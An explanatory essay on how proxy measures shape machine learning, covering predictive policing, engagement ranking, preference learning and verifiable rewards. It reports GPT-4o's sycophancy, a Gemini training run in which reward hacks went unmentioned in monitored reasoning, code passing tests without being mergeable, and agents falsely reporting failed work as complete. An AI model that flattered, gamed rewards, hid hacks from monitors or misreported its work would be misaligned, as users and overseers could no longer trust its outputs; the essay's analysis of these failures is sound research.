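Researchers have more reason to write about a proxy that fails than one that works, so famous failures are weak evidence of how often proxies fail. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) describe a more successful proxy in *Diagnosing Physician Error*. To find out which emergency patients doctors should test for a heart attack, they trained a model to predict the test results of patients whom doctors had tested.

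This label could have failed in the same way as the stroke codes. It didn't cover patients whom doctors had decided not to test, and those doctors might have noticed something missing from the records. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore checked what happened to patients when the model and the doctor disagreed, rather than assuming that the model was right. Doctors had tested many patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and those patients did not benefit. Doctors had also failed to test some high-risk patients. Some hospital shifts test more people than others, and this natural experiment confirmed both findings.

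The model was a research tool, so its success does not prove that a hospital would use it well. But it predicted something close to what doctors wanted to know, and the researchers could separately check the people whom the label left out. The care-management algorithm used cost as a stand-in for need, which was a less close match, and its users had apparently made no such check by race.

### Police records and crime

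Predictions can also change the records that a system learns from next. The PredPol software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can send patrols there. Its aim is to prevent crime, and its proxy is the crime that police have recorded. No city has a complete record of its crime, but police departments already have databases of incidents, which leave out offences that nobody reports and no officer sees.

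PredPol adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its estimate of the crime rate in area $r$ at time $t$ as

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}.$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the area's background rate. Each earlier incident, at time $t_i$, adds an amount that depends on $\theta$ and fades at a speed set by $\omega$. The formula doesn't use residents' race or income, which PredPol has presented as protection against bias, but it includes only crimes that the police know about.

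In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records of drug offences in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use. They made the estimates by combining a national survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas elsewhere. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records, it would have sent patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

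HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* explains that the Oakland data included reports of drug crime that led to no arrest, although people often describe the proxy as arrests alone. The survey has limits too, because national patterns may not match Oakland's and some people hide their drug use. Lum and Isaac argue that people have much more reason to hide drug use from the police than from a health survey.

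They then simulated feedback by assuming that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As they added those crimes to the records, the algorithm's predictions concentrated more and more on the areas it had already chosen.

Ensign and colleagues explain why with an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a town has one police officer and two areas, A and B. Each morning the police draw a ball to decide where the officer goes, and then put it back. If the officer finds a crime, they add a ball for that area. When the urn contains $n_A$ balls for A and $n_B$ for B, and a visit finds crime with probability $\lambda_A$ or $\lambda_B$, the chance that the next added ball is for A is

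$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}.$$

The number of new crimes recorded in an area therefore depends on both its crime rate and how many records it already has. Suppose the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Dividing patrols fairly, in proportion to these rates, would give A about 48% of them. In the model, A's share eventually falls to zero, because each crime recorded in B makes the next visit to B more likely. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the division settles at a random level that depends on how many records each started with, and further patrolling does not correct it.

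Residents' reports greatly reduce the error, because they come in from both areas wherever the officer is. If the police give equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives A 46.4% of the patrols, slightly below its fair share. The error grows when the areas differ more. With crime rates of 10% in A and 20% in the other area, A should get 33.3% of the patrols but gets 26.8%. These figures assume that residents report crime at the true rate, which is doubtful where people distrust the police.

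A simple repair is also to discard some of the crimes that officers discover, in proportion to the time they spend in each area. If police spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, this means discarding 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. Each area then contributes data in proportion to its crime rate. In simulations with Oakland data, this correction brought PredPol's predictions close to the right ratio. Like the new label in the hospital case, it changes only the algorithm's data.

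Evidence about actual predictions came later, when reporters found millions of them on an unsecured server. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, analysed more than 5.9 million predictions from 38 American cities and counties in *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). In 20 of these places, most White residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median or not at all. The same was true of most Black residents in only four places and of most Latino residents in seven. The Markup also reported that in Haverhill, Massachusetts, the software recommended patrols in neighbourhoods with three times the city's average Latino population.

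The Markup did not find the feedback loop. In the 11 police departments that provided arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day. Officers may have ignored the predictions, but most departments refused to release the records that would show whether they did. PredPol's founders had also reported that in Los Angeles, people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether software or human analysts chose the areas. This suggests the software was no more biased than the analysts, who may have relied on the same skewed records.

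The Markup also could not compare the predictions with the true amount of crime. PredPol's chief executive rejected a version of the algorithm that would have spread patrols more evenly, arguing that it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. This could be right for burglary, which victims often report, but the Oakland survey gives good reason to doubt it for drug offences. The case that the proxy does damage is therefore strong for some crimes, but the runaway loop has been shown only in models and simulations.

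### Engagement and value to the user

Social media companies would like to know which posts their users value. They can ask, but few people answer surveys or press a "do not recommend" button, while almost everyone leaves a record of clicks, replies and pauses. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or stay on it for at least two minutes. YouTube used watch time in a similar way. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) quotes Google's explanation that people who watch more are happier with what they found. Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who had worked on YouTube, objected that this rewarded conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe that all other media are lying keep watching.

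Chaslot's account is plausible, but it can't separate what the algorithm did from what viewers wanted. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe an audit of Twitter designed to separate the two. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then read the tweets in random order and reported how angry or partisan each one was, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

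People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. Comparing the first set of tweets with the second removes most of that effect. The audit measures the remaining differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much ratings vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium.

Twitter's ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after seeing the tweets the ranking selected.

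Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose, by 0.06 SD, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection, by 0.18 SD. So engagement was a weak but usable proxy for what people wanted to see in general, and a harmful one for politics. This makes sense if people often reply to political tweets because they are annoyed, since angry replies also count as engagement.

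In Twitter's internal experiments, the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. If that was the company's aim, the proxy worked. Users who wanted something other than what held their attention were worse off, and the company could not have learned this from engagement data alone.

Milli and colleagues also tried a different proxy, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. The new selection was less angry, partisan and hostile. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. What people say they want is still a proxy, as is a thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer, and it can omit something that matters to society, such as hearing from people who disagree. When the researchers broke ties between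 equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, readers saw far fewer attacks on opponents without seeing more tweets from their own side.

The audit covered a single period, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. It also measured feelings immediately after each tweet. Milli and colleagues cite experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on political hostility. The audit is therefore much better evidence about what the ranking selected, and whether people wanted it, than about lasting changes in their opinions.

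### Whose needs go unrecorded

Whether an illness enters hospital records depends on money, time and trust, which vary between groups. The errors therefore don't affect all groups equally, and larger samples don't average them out as they would most random errors. Suppose a patient's score is their need for care multiplied by the share of that need that gets recorded, and a programme admits everyone who scores at least 8. A patient with 90% of their need recorded gets in with a need of 8.9, while a patient with 60% recorded must have a need of 13.3, which is 50% higher. More data on both patients would make their scores more precise but wouldn't remove this difference.

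In policing, the danger is being recorded too much. Police record more of the offences in neighbourhoods they patrol heavily, which can bring more patrols. Police contact can also do harm in itself. The Markup cites a 2019 study which found that intensive policing in parts of New York lowered the school performance of Black boys living there. But where residents rarely call the police, victims may get too little protection. Whether poor records hurt people depends on whether a high score brings help or suspicion.

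Some people are missing from the data because they aren't users. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) describes navigation apps that minimised each driver's journey time by sending traffic off congested highways and through local streets. Residential traffic rose sharply, but the apps' objective left out the noise and danger to residents because they had no journey to shorten. Average journey times also increased. Each route was the quickest for the driver who took it, but the objective ignored the delay that one driver causes another. It took years for anyone to address the problem.

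A partial measure can also favour a group whose strengths are easy to count. Thomas describes essay-marking software that relies on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling, and cannot judge creativity. Computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words scores well. Students from mainland China received higher marks from the software than from expert human markers, possibly because they had memorised passages of suitable text. Students whose essays were original but plainly written had the most to lose, and a human marker had to read the essays to notice.

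## Does learning from human judgements bring the unmeasured back in?

Many readers can recognise an original essay, though few could write a formula for one. The designers of essay-marking software had no such formula, so their programs measured things like vocabulary and sentence length. They could instead have shown people two essays at a time, asked which was better, and trained a model to predict the answers. The training objective could then include whatever makes an essay good, without anyone having to define it. This is the strongest reply to the claim that machine learning favours what can be measured. Companies now use human preferences to help train their chatbots.

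### A backflip without a formula

Researchers had been training programs on human ratings for years when Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the idea to large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They were interested in tasks where people can recognise success but struggle to define it, such as scrambling an egg. In their best-known example, they taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips by watching pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and choosing the one they preferred. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could repeatedly do a backflip and land upright.

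Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how anyone would hand-engineer a reward for such behaviour. That was a little too pessimistic, because *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) compares its results with those of a program trained on a hand-coded backflip reward. A formula is possible, but the advantage of using human judges' comparisons is that nobody needs to find one. The judges in the 2017 experiment were the researchers themselves, who knew exactly what they were looking for.

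They ran a stricter test on tasks that already had a reward formula, which they hid from the program. For most of these tasks, contractors judged the program's behaviour after reading only a one- or two-sentence description of the task. In simulated robotics, programs trained on 700 human comparisons per task came close to matching ones trained on the real reward. In the driving game Enduro, the program trained on human judgements did better than one trained on the game's own score. A program that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it rarely scores, but the contractors also gave credit for getting closer to the other cars, which the score left out. The method did worse on the game Qbert, where the program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

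The experiment also shows how judgements can leave something out. The usual reward formulas for these robots deduct points for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Viewers can't see torque in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the deduction, which made the test fairer. But a robot could then strain its motors without losing any reward, so torque became an unmentioned attribute even though it is easy to measure.

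### From choices to a score

People can't judge everything a program does during training. In the 2017 experiments they gave feedback on less than 1% of it, and a reward model learned to score the rest. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. The program produces two outputs, such as two clips of a robot or two answers to a question.
2. A person chooses the better one, calls them equal, or reports being unable to compare them.
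3. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the choices people made.
4. Further training adjusts the program to earn higher scores from the reward model.
5. People compare some of the program's new outputs.

To turn scores into predictions, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives outputs $A$ and $B$ the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person chooses $A$ is

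$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot why winters are cold. Answer A is a correct paragraph about the tilt of the Earth. Answer B suggests shining a torch on a tilted ball and asks the pupil what happens to the patch of light. The reward model initially scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.5, so it predicts a 62% chance that a person will choose A, but a teacher chooses B.

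The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the teacher's choice, or $-\ln 0.38 \approx 0.97$. Training lowers the loss by raising B's score and lowering A's. If each score changes by an amount equal to the slope of the loss, A falls to 0.38 and B rises to 1.12, and the predicted chance of choosing B goes from 38% to 68%. In practice, training changes the reward model's parameters rather than the two scores directly, so answers that resemble B also gain. A few thousand judgements can therefore affect the scores of millions of answers, and the teacher never has to define what makes a question thought-provoking.

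The developers then train the chatbot to raise this score. They usually subtract a penalty, with a strength $\beta$, for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour. Suppose that A and B are the only possible answers and the chatbot originally gave each half the time. The best it can do under this objective is to give B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)/\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the model answers B 68% of the time, which is also the predicted chance that a person chooses B. With $\beta = 0.1$, it answers B 99.9% of the time. The weaker penalty allows much more optimisation pressure, so the model nearly always gives an answer that people prefer only about two times in three.

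The design of the reward model also limits which judgements it can learn. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that 300 comparisons were enough to teach the Hopper robot a double backflip when the reward model took earlier movements into account. Hopper failed to learn it when the reward model scored each moment separately. Scoring single moments leaves out how many times the robot has already turned, which the judges could see.

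### How countable features return

A reward model is trained on people's choices but not their reasons, so it learns to give weight to any feature that helps predict those choices. Length is likely to be one such feature. Suppose that hurried raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time when it has 100 extra words. The formula turns this into a score difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If the reward model extends the pattern linearly, 500 extra words add 2.03 points, as much as a difference in quality that would lead 88% of raters to choose the better answer. A long, empty answer could then score higher than a short, good one, even though no rater ever preferred such an answer.

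The right fix depends on where the error comes from. If raters judge well but the reward model has overgeneralised from their judgements, developers can correct it by asking the raters about long, empty answers. If the raters themselves are in a hurry and mistake length for quality, more comparisons of the same kind will reinforce the mistake in the reward model. Either kind of error could also lead the reward model to give higher scores to headings, bullet points and a confident tone.

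Christiano and colleagues found that when they collected all the human comparisons at the start of training on the game Pong, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. Collecting comparisons throughout training worked much better, because people could judge new behaviour as it appeared.

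Some of these features are familiar from current chatbots. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which models trained to follow instructions were wordy and overconfident, and tended to agree with users who were wrong. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers tested a related tendency, following a user's bad advice. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents that work through a computer's command line. The model passed 67.4% of the tasks, but only 36.0% when the researchers added plausible but wrong advice from the user. Its score partly recovered when they warned it to look out for bad suggestions.

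That test shows that following the user's suggestion can be a poor stand-in for serving the user's goal. It does not show how much of the problem comes from preference training, because it did not examine a reward model and bad advice can mislead even a program that has no tendency to please anyone.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effect of optimisation pressure more directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of the human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly, and checked those answers with the large model.

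They searched in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, a program writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the program itself. To compare them, the researchers used a distance $d$, the square root of a standard measure of how far the program's answers have moved from their original distribution. The large model's score closely followed these curves:

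$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

Here $a$ describes how quickly answers improve at first, and $b$ how quickly the improvement wears off. Each method has its own values. For example, if best-of-$n$ had $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, the large model's score would rise from 0 to a peak of 2 at $d = 2$, then fall back to 0 at $d = 4$. For this method, $d^2 = \ln n - (n-1)/n$, so it would be best to pick from about 150 answers, and picking from 24 million would be no better than taking the first one. The small model's score would keep rising throughout this range.

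In the experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons led to better answers. In reinforcement learning, penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping training early. Later theory suggests that true quality need not fall, because it keeps rising in Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case.

In this experiment the large model's judgement was correct by definition. The curves therefore show what happens when a reward model departs from its judge, but they can't show what happens when the judge overlooks something. Showing that requires a case where people's approval turned out to be misleading.

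### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of serving them well. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

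OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the causes. The company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

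Giving user ratings a small weight in the training signal can be enough to make training favour flattery over candour. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The candid answer wins on the primary signal alone, but if user ratings supply 20% of the total, it gets 0.64 and the flattering answer gets 0.66.

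These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that all of them may have contributed when combined.

Tests before the launch missed the problem. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written guidelines discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. However, some of the expert testers who talked to the model reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the positive test results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

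This is fairly good evidence for the substitution claim, because people noticed a possible gap between the scores and the aim, and those in charge followed the scores. But they followed them for only a few days, and the scores came partly from human judgements. A thumbs-up records someone's reaction to one answer, whereas the expert testers had spent longer with the model, knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave, and could report a problem that nobody had asked about.

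OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That August, it reported that its newer model, GPT-5, was substantially less sycophantic. Developers can therefore reduce this tendency, at least once they know to look for it.

### Penalising what a model admits

A judge may also have to rely on a model's description of what it did. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find reward hacking, such as code written to pass a test without doing the job. If training penalises reward hacking that appears in the reasoning, a model can avoid the penalty by doing it less or by not mentioning it.

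Google found evidence of the second outcome in an earlier training run, which was small and not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Google analysed the run in its October 2026 safety work on Gemini 4 Argon, which Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

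During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. A developer who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working.

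In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the penalty, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so this does not show that the reasoning had become useless. Human raters would create the same incentive if they marked down every admitted shortcut but missed the ones a model didn't mention.

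Google avoids training directly against its monitoring systems for this reason, according to a passage from the report that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Thezvi thinks that companies' usual practices have not yet applied enough optimisation pressure to do much damage to this kind of monitoring, though monitoring is getting harder for other reasons.

### What a quick choice leaves out

A backflip is an almost ideal subject for preference learning. It takes a second or two, viewers can see nearly everything that matters, and they agree on what one looks like. Readers can likewise often tell that an explanation is clear or a reply is rude without being able to state a rule, and a reward model can learn to predict those reactions. Preference learning is therefore a real answer to the claim that machine learning can use only what someone has defined or counted.

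Other qualities take longer to appear than a judgement takes to make. The contractors in the 2017 experiments spent an average of three to five seconds on each comparison. A teacher can see in a minute that an answer is clear, but needs weeks to find out whether the pupil remembers it or has become more curious. Jo and colleagues use the term "false satisfaction" for an exchange that feels successful but works against the user's longer-term goals. In one of their examples, a student asks for the solutions to a set of problems and gets them, with every step explained, but doesn't learn the material. The student might well choose that answer over one that offered only a hint.

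Jo and colleagues also question whether users have a settled preference for a model to learn. People often work out what they want by trying things, and a polished first draft can make them settle on an idea too early. The researchers examined two training methods meant to help models work with users over several turns. Models trained with one method often produced finished work before the user had made the important decisions, while models trained with the other tended to ask generic questions that delayed any help. The researchers looked at selected scenarios and did not measure failure rates, but their observations suggest that judging a longer conversation does not solve the problem by itself.

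If one person makes each comparison, the reward model also has to combine the judgements of people who disagree. If 60% of raters choose a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, the formula gives the blunt answer a lead of 0.41. The lead is the same whether every rater is nearly indifferent and chooses the blunt answer six times in ten, or the raters form two groups and the gentle answer matters a great deal to the smaller one. With a single score for each answer and $\beta = 0.1$, the chatbot would give the blunt answer about 98% of the time in both cases. A larger sample would make the estimate of 60% more precise, but the developers still couldn't tell which case they were in.

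A choice also doesn't record how much is at stake. The formula infers the size of a preference from how consistently people choose. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a medical answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, while only 70% prefer a version with an important safety warning, because the others find it tedious. Removing the mistake then adds $\ln(95/5) \approx 2.94$ points to the score, and including the warning adds $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$. If these effects add up, an answer with neither the mistake nor the warning scores higher than one with both. Raters might choose the warning if someone thought to ask them to compare those two answers directly, and their choices would then correct the scores.

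Rewarding a whole answer can also change qualities that nobody meant to change. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measured such side effects by asking language models to judge actions in everyday scenarios before and after an attempt to strengthen or weaken one value, such as security or pleasure. The attempts often shifted the models' judgements about other values too. Two attempts with similar effects on the intended value could differ in how closely the other values shifted together, and a test of the intended value alone would not detect this difference. Their measure counts coordinated shifts whether good or bad, so it does not show that the side effects are harmful.

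Finally, people sometimes cannot say which of two outputs is better. Christiano and colleagues let their judges report that they could not compare two clips, and left those pairs out of the data. For ties, they trained the reward model to predict an even chance of either choice. The reward model still scored the clips that judges could not compare, so the program could receive more reward for one than for the other.

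## Is AI widening the gap between goals that are easy and hard to measure?

People can compare two backflips in seconds but might need decades to compare two education policies. If AI improves fastest where feedback is quick and easy to get, some goals will become much easier to pursue while others stay about as hard as they are now. Paul Christiano, who worked on the backflip experiment, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that this difference could cause humanity to gradually lose control over the future.

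### Christiano's argument

In Christiano's first example, someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which ones work. Trial and error is not a reliable way to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help worked. The person helping him needs to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well.

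Christiano gives five pairs of goals like these:

| Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Improving reported life satisfaction | Helping people live good lives |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

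People already find easily measured goals easier to pursue. Machine learning adds to that advantage because it can test far more strategies. Suppose the persuasiveness of campaign messages follows a bell curve. A volunteer who tries ten messages and keeps the best can expect it to be about 1.5 standard deviations better than average, while a program that tries a million can expect about 4.9. If nobody can score the messages for how well they help voters think, neither the volunteer nor the program can select for that, however many they try. The advantage grows slowly, though, since 100,000 times as many trials produce only about three times the gain.

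Christiano then applies this to society. Companies would measure the value they deliver by their profits, and eventually make those profits largely by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them. At first people would notice such problems and fix them with better proxies or special rules. Later the system would become too complex for people to fix without automated trial and error, which would again be aimed at something easy to measure. Since people would be getting richer for a while, most of them might never agree that something had gone wrong.

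The argument combines two claims, that AI is widening the gap and that the wider gap causes harm, and the first could be true without the second. If AI made medical scans ten times better and doctors' conversations with patients twice as good, the gap between them would grow, but patients would gain from both. They would lose out if hospitals cut conversations to pay for scans. Similarly, people would lose out if campaigns got better at persuading them faster than they got better at judging the campaigns' claims.

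### What a checkable answer makes possible

A *verifiable reward* comes from an automatic check, such as a test suite, an answer key or a proof checker. In a common way of training language models with such rewards, the developers repeat these steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, for example 16.
2. A program checks each solution and gives it 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure.
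3. Training makes solutions that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

If two of the 16 solutions pass, the average score is 0.125, so each success counts for +0.875 and each failure for −0.125. If none pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers can repeat this for millions of answers because no person has to read them.

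In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei calls this the *verifier's law*, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is easy to verify in this sense when it meets five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
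- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions from better to worse.

A sudoku takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. A new diet takes seconds to invent, but finding out whether it improves people's health takes years. People can sometimes make a task easier to check by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key. Hobbyists who use AI to rebuild a video game's source code already have something like an answer key, because they can automatically compare the result with the original game.

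The conditions also explain why learning from human judgements helps with some tasks more than others. A reward model can rank thousands of chatbot answers quickly, but raters often disagree and its scores are an imperfect measure of quality. The verifier's law therefore predicts that AI will improve at such tasks more slowly than at arithmetic but faster than at devising diets.

Wei supports the law with the history of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks have been easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also points out that benchmarks that are hard to verify are less likely to become popular, so this history includes few of them for comparison.

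Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, thinks AI has recently improved more in programming and mathematics than in writing or consulting, where there is no clear score to optimise (The Decoder, *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, 2026).

### Proofs, and code that passes its tests

Mathematics has provided the strongest evidence for the verifier's law. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. According to *AI #196* (2026), Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, a person would need more than 16 years to read the long version and less than a month to read the short one.

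Shortening the proof could help people understand it, though it did not make the proof more correct. Length is only a proxy for how easy a proof is to understand, since a short proof can be harder to follow than a long one. According to the same newsletter, AI is "remarkably bad" at writing. That fits the verifier's law, but it is one commentator's opinion, and there is no common scale for comparing a proof with an essay.

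Software allows a closer comparison, because an automatic test and an experienced programmer can judge the same piece of work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that AI-written code could pass its tests without being ready to add to the project. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* mentions a METR follow-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. The follow-up found that maintainers of such projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. At that rate, a model whose code passes the tests 80% of the time produces acceptable code only about 40% of the time. Maintainers also want code that is easy to read and fits the rest of the project, which the tests don't measure.

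This is good evidence that test scores overstate how useful the code is. It doesn't show that readability and fit are being neglected, because they may have been improving along with the scores.

In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades AI-written code changes by whether a maintainer would merge them. OpenAI has since used it to present its newest models, so AI developers now have a reason to aim for something closer to what maintainers want.

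Grading code on whether it can be merged may narrow the gap, but the grade is still a proxy. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), a review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, describes the model as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but poor at working out what the user wants. This is one reviewer's impression rather than a controlled test, but it describes the kind of failure that a better benchmark could hide.

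### Work with no answer key

Research is harder to score than code, because part of the work is deciding which question to ask and what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of work using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each paper's main question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra computing power for experiments and internet access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

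The agents did all the engineering without human help, but made little progress on the questions themselves. The authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

The agents had received useful feedback while they worked. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their budget for using the model unspent. A lack of feedback therefore can't fully explain the failure. The reviews showed that the papers were not good enough, but the agents didn't work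 out how to fix them. This fits Christiano's claim that some goals require understanding as well as trial and error.

The study was small. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer, and no human team worked under the same limits. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

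They chose the original authors as judges because ordinary peer review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Developers who trained a model on reviewers' decisions would face the same inconsistency and would have to wait months for each result.

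The lack of an automatic check also makes failures harder to notice. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of ten models in which 641 of 849 failed runs, or 75.5%, ended with a message that the work was complete. A user with a test suite would catch the false report immediately, but one who had asked for a business plan might not. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* argues that the most troublesome cases are those where bad work by AI is both hard to detect and expensive.

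### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They cite the rejected papers as early evidence, but they also worked on that study, so their essay does not independently confirm it. The study tested agents only once, so it cannot show whether the gap is growing.

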